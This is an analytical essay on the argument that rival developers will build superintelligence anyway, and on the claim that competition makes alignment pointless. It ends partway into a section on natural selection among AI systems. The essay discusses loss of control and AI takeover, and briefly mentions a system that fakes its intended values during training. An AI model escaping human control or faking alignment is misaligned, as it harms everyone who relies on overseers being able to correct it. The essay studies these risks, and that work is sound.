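# If we do not build superintelligence, will someone else? The argument from rival developers and what it implies for alignment

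## The two arguments and where they come from

The argument from rival developers is a common objection to slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI). People who make it say that someone will build a superintelligent machine anyway, and that a company or country that holds back will only end up at the mercy of one that did not. A second argument, often made alongside it, is that competition will eventually replace humans with AI whatever anyone does, so there is little point in trying to make AI systems do what people want. Both arguments are older than the companies that now lead the field.

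### Basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all intellectual work. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good similarly described an "ultraintelligent machine". He reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is intellectual work, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The passage is well known partly because the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted it in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Developers today speak more often of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Many of them expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence because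 of Good's reasoning.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A system aligned with a dictator would carry out the dictator's wishes, which might harm everyone else. Alignment is difficult when a system is more capable than the people supervising it. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the AI company Anthropic compares these supervisors to a chess novice, who can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. If the supervisors fail, the result may be loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

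A race is competition in which developers give up some safety for speed because they fear a rival will be first. The front-runner's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present capability. Safety and speed conflict because alignment may carry an "alignment tax", the extra cost, delay or loss of performance from aligning a system. A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

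### The overtaking argument

With its premises written out, the argument from rival developers, or overtaking argument, is short:

1. It is possible to build superintelligence.
2. If we do not build it, some rival will.
3. Whoever has superintelligence will dominate everyone who does not.
4. Therefore we should build it first, or at least we should not slow down.

"We" refers to whoever is speaking, which could be a laboratory, a government or an alliance of democracies. To get from dominance to the conclusion, the speaker must also judge, often without saying so, that the rival's dominance would be worse than their own.

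Some people use the argument to call for a national effort to win. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, defends a much narrower conclusion in the comments under Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI* (2025), an essay against the idea that AGI is inevitable. He worries that the closer the race between the United States and China is when AI reaches and passes human level, the less time either side can spare for alignment. If the United States slows down early and alone, he argues, it will narrow its lead and have less room to pause later, when a pause would matter more. He supports an agreement between governments, and wants them to have the power to restrain their own companies. He compares this to his position on nuclear weapons, where he favours negotiated cuts in arsenals but opposes NATO destroying all its warheads by itself.

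"Someone else" can also mean different parties. Often it is another company, as it was for the founders of OpenAI, who had Google in mind. A government can in principle bind all the companies on its territory, so a national law could hold back domestic rivals. When the rival is another country, nearly always China in American versions of the argument, restraint requires an agreement between states. Shulman, who makes the same distinction, writes that the American and Chinese governments can each stop their own companies from racing recklessly, but that a government would need to be far more convinced of the danger to do so while a foreign competitor carried on.

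A third possibility is that the "someone else" is a later generation, in which case refusing to build superintelligence today would only delay it, even if no rival is close behind. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take roughly this view in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies humanity develops, and in what order. They think AI agents that fully replace human labour are so useful that people will inevitably create them, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

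### Who has used it, and for what

Vinge gave a clear early version at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge did not urge anyone to hurry. He did not expect the winner to gain a useful tool, because a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He thought people would still have some influence over the starting conditions.

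Twenty-two years later the argument helped to start OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the people who built it would receive start-up-style pay. The project would also comply with all regulation and aggressively support it. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation", and OpenAI was founded that December. The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and the newsletter Internal Tech Emails reprinted it in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

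The same court file shows that the fear of a rival extended to one of OpenAI's own founders. In September 2017 two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and Altman about a proposed new corporate structure. They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, might create one. But the structure under negotiation offered Musk himself a path to "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. The founders all accepted that whoever has the technology dominates, but they no longer agreed about who could safely hold it.

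Others have applied the argument to work they had already done. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, reports that Hinton regretted his life's work and told the New York Times he took comfort in "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." But in the same interview he said companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

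By then the idea was familiar in the industry. Altman had told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The Guardian opinion article *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) cites the remark and summarizes the reasoning inside AI laboratories: if we don't build it, someone else will, and less responsibly.

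Those last words turn the argument into a reason for cautious people to join in. Anthropic is the best-known case. Researchers who left OpenAI in 2021 founded it with the stated aim of putting safety first, yet it builds some of the most capable systems in the world. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic gave a mainly scientific reason. It argued that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers who want to study either need access to the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems of the day. The company acknowledged that such research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It also wrote that no one yet knew how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably, and that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems.

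Anthropic makes the argument from rivals explicitly in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It calls its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Here "someone else" is a less careful company, and building first is supposed to change how the technology arrives, since it is expected to arrive anyway.

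Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the argument its fullest geopolitical form. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems smarter than people, and on 4 June 2024 he released a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*, as Kannegieter (2024) recounts in Lawfare. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside it, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so he also had a financial interest in the subject.

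The chapter on rivals, *The Free World Must Prevail*, opens with the claim about dominance. Aschenbrenner draws an analogy to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons some 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that superintelligent researchers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the coalition's. It might even let the leader find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they could fire. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of months could be decisive.

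Aschenbrenner points to China to support the claim that a rival will build superintelligence. By his account, China could already make good enough chips, though at greater expense. It had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire United States has, and it could steal American algorithms or trained models from poorly guarded laboratories. He concludes that "the United States must win".

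Safety is a large part of this case for racing. Aschenbrenner expects the passage to superintelligence to be dangerous, and thinks developers may need to pause for something like six months in the middle of it to make sure they can trust and control their systems. A country two years ahead could pause, but he writes that one only two months ahead would have no margin and would almost certainly race on. He calls an international treaty "fanciful", because any state that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see what it could gain by breaking out of the treaty first. He concludes that the United States should build a long lead and use part of it for safety.

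Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combined the laboratory's version of the argument with the national one in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He called progress in AI "inexorable" but wrote that people could steer it. He wanted democracies to build powerful AI before autocracies, and he hoped that restrictions on selling advanced chips to China would give them a lead of one or two years, some of which they could use to learn what happens inside AI models. If the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected geopolitical pressure to make any slowdown all but impossible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause infeasible, but he now wants to slow frontier AI development.

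### The replacement argument

In the overtaking argument the winner is a group of people who have superintelligence at their disposal. The replacement argument has a different winner, the AI itself, and the question of which company or country came first loses most of its interest. Its steps are these:

1. No government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how AI develops.
2. Researchers will find out how intelligence works, and will go on past human level to superintelligence.
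3. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain the most resources and power.
4. Therefore AI will replace humans as the dominant power, whatever anyone does.
5. Therefore alignment is unnecessary or pointless.

The steps up to replacement closely follow an argument by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. He set them out in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, adding that the successors might be augmented humans instead of machines. Sutton thinks people should welcome the change. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, one to embrace "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

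His view of alignment is more complicated than the last step suggests. The Canadian technology outlet BetaKit reported on his talk at a conference in Edmonton in *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*. He listed letters calling for a pause, and calls to align AI to people's goals, among the attempts at "centralized control" that he opposes. But he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly and that people should try to make the future good. He doubted that people could agree on universal values to teach their successors, or that one species was entitled to decide how the future should go.

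The claims that alignment is unnecessary and that it is pointless also have separate histories. The roboticist Hans Moravec's work provided support for the first. *Mind Children* (1988) predicted robots that could carry on human culture, and improve themselves, without human genes. Our DNA would then be "out of a job", having lost an evolutionary race. *The Age of Robots* (1993) suggested that such machines could be seen as a "worthy successor". People who see them that way may find little to regret in being replaced.

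The argument that alignment is pointless owes more to Vinge, who expected competition to defeat it. He wrote that one could try to build rules into a superhuman mind, but that rules strict enough to work would leave it clearly less able than versions without them. Human competitors would then favour the more dangerous machines. This is an extreme form of the alignment tax, and it connects the two arguments, because fear of being overtaken leads developers to drop the safeguards, and the systems without safeguards then displace the developers. Some adherents of effective accelerationism, a recent Silicon Valley movement, argue that AGI is inevitable without appealing to competitors at all. They derive its inevitability from the second law of thermodynamics, and their manifesto describes the engine of progress as one that "cannot be stopped".

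### The main reply

The main reply to the overtaking argument is that a rival gains from a superintelligence only if the rival can control it, so the argument assumes that someone has solved alignment. If no one has, the rival's system is a catastrophe for the rival too.

The dispute over this reply is partly conceptual, about what it would mean to overtake anyone with a system that one cannot steer. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out when a developer who understands the danger would race anyway, and experiments and simulation games to test whether people behave as the models predict. The history of nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies includes cases in which states raced, held back, or misjudged how close their rivals were. Other evidence concerns how far apart the leading developers are now, whether any of them can align a superintelligence, and whether governments,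 companies and the public would accept a slowdown. The replacement argument also needs evidence about whether the goals people give AI systems could survive competition among those systems.

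## Whether a rival can overtake everyone with a superintelligence it does not control

According to the overtaking argument, whoever has superintelligence will dominate everyone else. In one sense, a company has a superintelligence once it has built one and is running it. But the company can use the system against others only if the system does what the company wants. The main reply to the argument depends on this difference between building a superintelligence and controlling one.

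### The reply step by step

1. Suppose that we hold back and a rival builds a superintelligence.
2. The rival either controls the system or does not.
3. If the rival controls it, the rival can dominate everyone else.
4. If the rival does not control it, the system pursues goals of its own and overtakes the rival along with everyone else. Being first was worth nothing.
5. So a rival can overtake us only if it has solved alignment, at least well enough to keep its own system obedient.

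In the last step, alignment means alignment with the rival's goals, so a rival that solved it would pose the threat described in the overtaking argument.

Careful statements of the case for racing already include the condition that a developer must control the system as well as build it. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), sets out premises much like those of the overtaking argument, but assigns the decisive strategic advantage to whoever controls AGI while competitors do not. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) adds that nuclear weapons need human operators, while a superintelligence would act on its own. Losing control of a system strong enough to decide a war between great powers would be catastrophic. It is hard to believe that a system could defeat China's armed forces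 and yet pose no danger to the United States if it stopped obeying Americans.

The reply limits how likely a rival's victory can be, but does not prove that the rival will fail. Suppose someone thinks a rival has a 90% chance of building superintelligence, and only a 10% chance of controlling it if it does. They should then put the chance of living under that rival at 9%, and the chance of the rival building a superintelligence it does not control at 81%.

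### "Suicide race" and "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives one version of the reply in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He was answering Amodei's proposal for an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and use it to gain military superiority. Tegmark writes that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas in a "suicide race" both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. A month later, in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he used the same phrase to argue against a recommendation that the US Congress fund a crash programme to build AGI.

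Tegmark calls it a suicide race because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He argues that most alignment work has trained language models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, software tools and other components, and thinks research on controlling such hybrids is extremely primitive. If a company said it had an alignment plan but had to hide it from competitors, he would not believe it, because a company that lost the race would be far better off if the winner could control its system than if no one could. This argument seems to overlook an honest reason for secrecy. A company's alignment methods could also make its systems more capable, in which case publishing them would help a competitor win.

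Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further, arguing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI (see AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*). In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the book's online supplement, they respond to the suggestion that the "good guys" should hurry to stay ahead. They compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, even though they ignored it. No one has such a manual for AI, and an AI does not take on its builders' preferences just because they are closest to it, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence or how good the builders' intentions are.

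*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that a government that understood the danger would have no incentive to build superintelligence and would want to help enforce a ban, out of fear for its own citizens' lives. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who expect cheating are imagining a gamble with a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some states might believe those are the odds, and that some might take that gamble. So even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the technology, their prediction depends on what rival leaders believe.

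The two versions lead to different policies. Tegmark would go "full steam ahead" with AI that people can control, and allow AGI once a developer could give quantitative guarantees of its safety, as makers of jet engines must. Yudkowsky and Soares want the whole race to superintelligence halted, and hope for decades of delay. Both versions rest on disputed judgements. Kannegieter finds that Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

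### Answers to the reply

#### A rival may succeed and use the power badly

The most direct answer accepts every step of the reply but disputes the further premise that the rival will fail at alignment. If the rival succeeds, it gets what the overtaking argument says it will. People who give this answer usually have lasting totalitarian rule in mind, which some may think is as bad as extinction or worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

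The answer also depends on the claim "better us than them". A superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies could also defeat domestic institutions. AI Frontiers asks how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled such a system, or how courts could enforce their rulings against it. A coup or a single corrupt official could then turn a democracy into an autocracy. OpenAI's founders faced the same problem in their 2017 negotiations over Elon Musk's control. So the comparison has to be between the people who would actually control each system, because the national constitutions they live under now may be a poor guide.

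Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* doubts that it matters so much who wins. It argues that if nobody could revolt against the people who controlled a superintelligence, those people would have no need for prison camps, and there would be enough wealth for everyone to live as they pleased. Today's political quarrels may not carry over to such a world. But rulers have also oppressed people out of ideology or cruelty, and unlimited wealth would not remove those motives.

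#### A careful developer may run a lower risk

Anthropic's bet and Aschenbrenner's plan for a long American lead both depend on some developers being less likely than others to fail at alignment. If a careless developer has a 40% chance of losing control and a careful one has a 20% chance, it matters a great deal which of them builds superintelligence first, even though both chances are appalling. Anthropic says it works at the frontier partly to do safety research there, which might also widen the difference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, though they oppose racing, note that very capable systems might eventually do alignment research themselves.

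Yudkowsky and Soares reply that care is of little use to developers who don't understand what they are building. They also doubt that carelessness will hold the worst developers back. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they note that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests and Boeing played down flaws in the 737 MAX, yet both companies remained giants in competitive industries.

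The careful developer therefore has to finish first, even though care takes time. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm the Chinese government without unacceptable consequences. The plan also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that in the current administration. They prefer joint research on alignment, which would make whoever came first more likely to align their system. Joint research would not satisfy someone who mainly fears the rival's rule, though, because the rival could still be the one who controls the safer superintelligence.

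#### AI short of superintelligence may be enough

The reply assumes that any AI powerful enough to give a rival the advantage would also be too powerful to control, but a rival might gain a military advantage from weaker systems that it can control. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China is betting on something like this. Its models might be one or two years behind American ones, but if it has already built them into humanoid robots, drones and missile targeting, they could be more valuable than a smarter system that only answers questions in a data centre. Tegmark agrees that today's military AI is controllable, because commanders do not want to lose control of their own weapons.

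This is a good reason to fear falling behind in AI but a weaker reason to build superintelligence, because a country can match its rival's drones without superintelligence. Military superiority also often falls short of dominance. Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. He adds that an AI system might be able to take over or destabilise civilisation without being able to reliably deliver victory to the side that built it.

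*Winning arms races*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, discusses what the winner of an arms race would do next. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed bombing Moscow before the Soviet Union could catch up, which could in theory have preserved American nuclear supremacy. The United States was never going to do it, and its monopoly ended. A lead in AI might be just as temporary if no one were prepared to use it.

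The hardest case arises on the way to superintelligence, while rivals are still competing over systems they can control. They may gain a real advantage at each step and may have no clear sign that the next system will be uncontrollable. They could then enter a suicide race without either side deciding to.

#### Aligned systems may defend against misaligned ones

If several developers have powerful AI and a rival loses control of its superintelligence, the other developers' systems might resist it. An uncontrolled superintelligence therefore might not overtake everyone. This possibility also gives a developer that can align its systems a reason to build early, so that the defence is in place before a careless rival builds superintelligence.

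The defence's success depends on whether advanced AI helps attackers or defenders more. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect it to help attackers, for instance by making biological weapons easier to invent. Others, such as the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an aligned system may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. The defence also requires somebody to have solved alignment already, and a developer that builds early without doing so only adds another uncontrolled system.

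#### Imperfect control may be good enough

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether an AI that no one controls must be catastrophic. She observes that people also differ from one another in their values, so an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than having other people in charge. Some writers have argued that leaving a single value, such as boredom, out of an AI could ruin the future. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a drawing of a face, a mistake that image generators trained on many faces hardly ever make. She also thinks customers may prefer systems that pursue goals less relentlessly, because relentless ones cause expensive side effects.

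On this view, the rival might end up with a powerful system that was somewhat misaligned but still useful, and could overtake others without having fully solved alignment. Grace acknowledges an important exception for a system that understood its situation, which might pretend to have the intended values during training when its real values could be almost anything. If she is right about other cases, building would be less risky for us as well as for the rival, but this doesn't show which side should win the race.

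### Why a failed rival is still a danger

If a rival lost control of a superintelligence, neither the rival nor the people who held back would have won. The reply therefore does not show that holding back is safe. It means the danger is the rival losing control rather than the rival winning, which makes stopping the rival more attractive than beating it to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the overtaking argument that one company's restraint would be futile. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, they write that if OpenAI shut down, then Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or some other company or nation would "destroy the world in its stead". They conclude that governments should halt the race everywhere, monitor compliance and, as a last resort, use military force against a country that insisted on building superintelligence. They cite the limited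 American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

The obvious weakness of that precedent is that Iran had no nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless, though they think either country might take the risk if it believed the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Stopping a great power would probably require its agreement.

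Tracking computer chips is the most practical way to check compliance with such an agreement. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that no one can continue the race at anything like the current pace without huge quantities of chips and the energy to run them, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would limit the scale of AI training, track chips and prohibit some research. Its drafters believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they say the political will does not exist. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* warns that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor.

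Understanding the reply may not be enough to stop a race either. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each fears even more that the other will get it first. That fear makes sense only if each side thinks that it or its rival has a fair chance of controlling the technology, because otherwise neither would gain anything by getting it first.

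Many people in the industry seem to be in roughly this position. TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* reports Amodei saying that almost every decision he makes is "balanced on the edge of a knife", because building too fast risks humanity losing control and building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing at all costs "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him and describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone.

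### A break-even example

We can weigh these considerations with a simple calculation. Let *d* be the chance of disaster if we build, *r* the chance of disaster if a rival builds, and *q* the chance that a rival builds if we stop. A safe win for us is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A world run by a rival in control of its system is worth *v*, and a world where nobody builds for now is worth *s*.

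If we build, the outcome is worth 1 − *d* on average. If we hold back, a rival builds with probability *q* and keeps control with probability 1 − *r*, and otherwise nobody builds. So building is better only if

1 − *d* > *q*(1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *q*)*s*

Suppose *r* = 0.4, *v* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9. If a rival builds, the outcome is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to us on average, so holding back is worth 0.9 − 0.6*q*. If our own chance of disaster is 0.2, building is worth 0.8, which is better than holding back once *q* exceeds about 17%. If our chance of disaster is 0.5, *q* must exceed about 67%. If it is 0.7, building is worth 0.3, which is no better than holding back even if the rival is certain to build.

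The value of *v* reflects the idea of "better us than them". The table shows how likely a rival must be for building to be the better choice, with *r* and *s* unchanged.

| Value of a world run by the rival (*v*) | Our risk *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (worse than disaster) | 8% | 33% | 50% |
| 0 (as bad as disaster) | 11% | 44% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 67% | a tie at 100% |
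| 0.8 | 24% | 95% | never |
| 1 (as good as our own win) | 33% | never | never |

Someone who thinks a rival's rule would be worse than extinction can justify building superintelligence at a 70% risk of disaster, provided a rival is more likely than not to build it. That person should also hope that any rival who builds it loses control of it. On these numbers, someone who does not mind who wins should never build at a 50% risk, because the rival is less likely to cause a disaster.

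Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe from AI at 10–25%, a figure that Yudkowsky and Soares quote against Anthropic. He was not estimating the risk if Anthropic in particular wins, but if we use his figure for *d* with the original values, building becomes the better choice at some *q* between 0% and 25%. Amodei could therefore defend building on these assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares would put both *d* and *r* close to 1, which would make building almost never worthwhile.

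If the rival is certain to fail (*r* = 1) while our own risk remains 0.2, the chance of a rival needed to justify building falls from 17% to 11%. Building becomes more attractive because holding back leaves the world exposed to the rival's disaster. The reply counts against building only if whatever would make the rival fail would make us fail too.

We can represent that by giving both sides the same risk. Building is then the better choice only if *q* exceeds 50% when the shared risk is 0.4, 80% when it is 0.7, and 94% when it is 0.9. At a shared risk of 1, building is never better. At any lower risk, it is still better if the rival is certain to build, though the gain may be tiny. When alignment is very unlikely to succeed, even a modest chance of stopping everyone is worth more than building first. At a shared risk of 0.9, for example, building is worth 0.10 and leaving the field to a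 certain rival is worth 0.05, but an agreement that cut the rival's chance of building from 100% to 90% would raise the value of holding back to 0.135.

The formula leaves out several important things, and two matter most. First, it assumes that if we build, we will be first. If we have only an even chance of being first, and the rival builds if we are not, then with *d* = 0.2 and the original values, building is worth 0.55 and *q* must exceed 58% instead of 17%. Second, the formula assumes that racing changes neither *d* nor *q*. If haste raised our own risk from 0.2 to 0.5, that alone would raise the threshold for *q* from 17% to 67%. A rival might also start racing because we did, or hold back if we held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and stress that a country can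 influence what its opponent does. The models in later sections let these quantities change with the players' choices.

The number for *s* is also a simplification. A world where nobody builds superintelligence for now must still decide what to do later, and in the meantime it goes without any benefits a safe one would have brought.

### Whether "someone else would do it" excuses the act

The calculation compares the results of each choice, but a person may be unsure that results are all that matter. Hinton called "somebody else would have" the normal excuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined that excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who agrees that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons, but takes a job doing it because someone else would otherwise take it. Glover notes that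 somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber at Belsen, so if the excuse is sound, it is hard to think of a wrong it could not be used to defend. Yet he thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he does, will find the excuse difficult to answer.

Glover separates acts that make a very small difference from acts that make none. He imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a lunch of a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. On the second, because they have moral doubts, each takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which comes to one lunch. By the same reasoning, one engineer among thousands who speed up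 a dangerous project cannot treat their contribution as nothing.

This does not settle the scientist's case, because someone else would have made the same contribution. Glover also does not think it helps to ask "What if everyone did that?" A country that asked this question in a nuclear stand-off, and ignored how other countries would behave, might disarm alone and be annihilated. A very similar fear motivates the overtaking argument.

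Glover himself answers by looking at side effects. If the scientist refuses the job, he could do useful research instead, while the person who replaces him might not have done any. Refusing on principle may also slightly change what other scientists find acceptable, and it lets him campaign against the kind of research he refused to do without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he must keep up a deception that may spread to the rest of his life. Some side effects also feed on themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, when people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell it too.

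A spiral of this kind may have operated in AI. Google's work gave OpenAI's founders a reason to start, and some of OpenAI's researchers later left to found Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares have heard of people who said they were so afraid of Demis Hassabis that they had to start their own frontier companies. Others then cited each new developer as one more reason to hurry. The founders of a new company add a competitor, unlike a scientist who fills a vacant post, so they can hardly say that they made no difference.

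Glover admits that side effects do not always decide the matter. He imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no hope of other work, whose refusal would influence nobody. Two years earlier Bernard Williams, another English philosopher, had used a similar case to argue against judging acts only by their consequences. In his example, George is a chemist in poor health with small children and no job. An older colleague offers him work in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously.

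If only consequences matter, George should apparently accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what his eager replacement would do as for what he does himself, and requires him to set aside one of his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans make that useful. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity. He did not think integrity always outweighs consequences, however. In his companion case, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a traveller named Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

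A safety-minded AI developer resembles George more than it resembles Glover's scientist, because it claims to improve the outcome by taking the place of someone more reckless, not just that its work makes no difference. Someone who agrees with Williams may still refuse to build a system that could kill everyone, whatever others do, while someone who agrees with Glover will want to know whether the developer's claim is true, including whether a careful developer displaces a reckless one or only gives it another competitor to race against.

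*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes the general problem, in which many similar acts together do great harm but no single act seems to change the result, so someone who judges acts only by their consequences seems unable to condemn any of them. The pure form of the excuse requires *q* to be exactly 1, but in practice people are rarely certain that their own act will change nothing, and they can weigh the chance that it will make a difference.

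Near the end of his paper, Glover considers what would happen if people came to believe that a harmful act is permissible whenever it makes no difference. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains in its notes on the paper that people might use this belief to justify terrible things on flimsy evidence. One suggestion is to keep the principle secret from most people. That is no longer possible in AI, because companies publish the argument themselves. The people who judge that someone worse would replace them also often own shares in the company that would otherwise have to stop.

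## Whether being replaced by competition would make alignment pointless

The replacement argument uses a forecast about competition to conclude that alignment isn't worth working on. It depends on three claims: that AI systems will outcompete people, that aligned AI systems will lose to unaligned ones, and that the outcome is acceptable or nobody can influence it. Many people accept the forecast but reject the conclusion. Some of the most detailed work on how machines could displace us comes from researchers who want more alignment work as a result.

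### Natural selection among machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among AI systems will work much like biological evolution. He points out that natural selection can happen without genes or living things if three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals differ from one another, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies adapt models to different jobs, build new models from the code, data and training methods of old ones, and abandon models that do badly. Web browsers have already evolved in this way. Internet Explorer fell out of use, and Microsoft's replacement for it runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

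Biologists use the Price equation to track how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next, and nothing in it refers to biology:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

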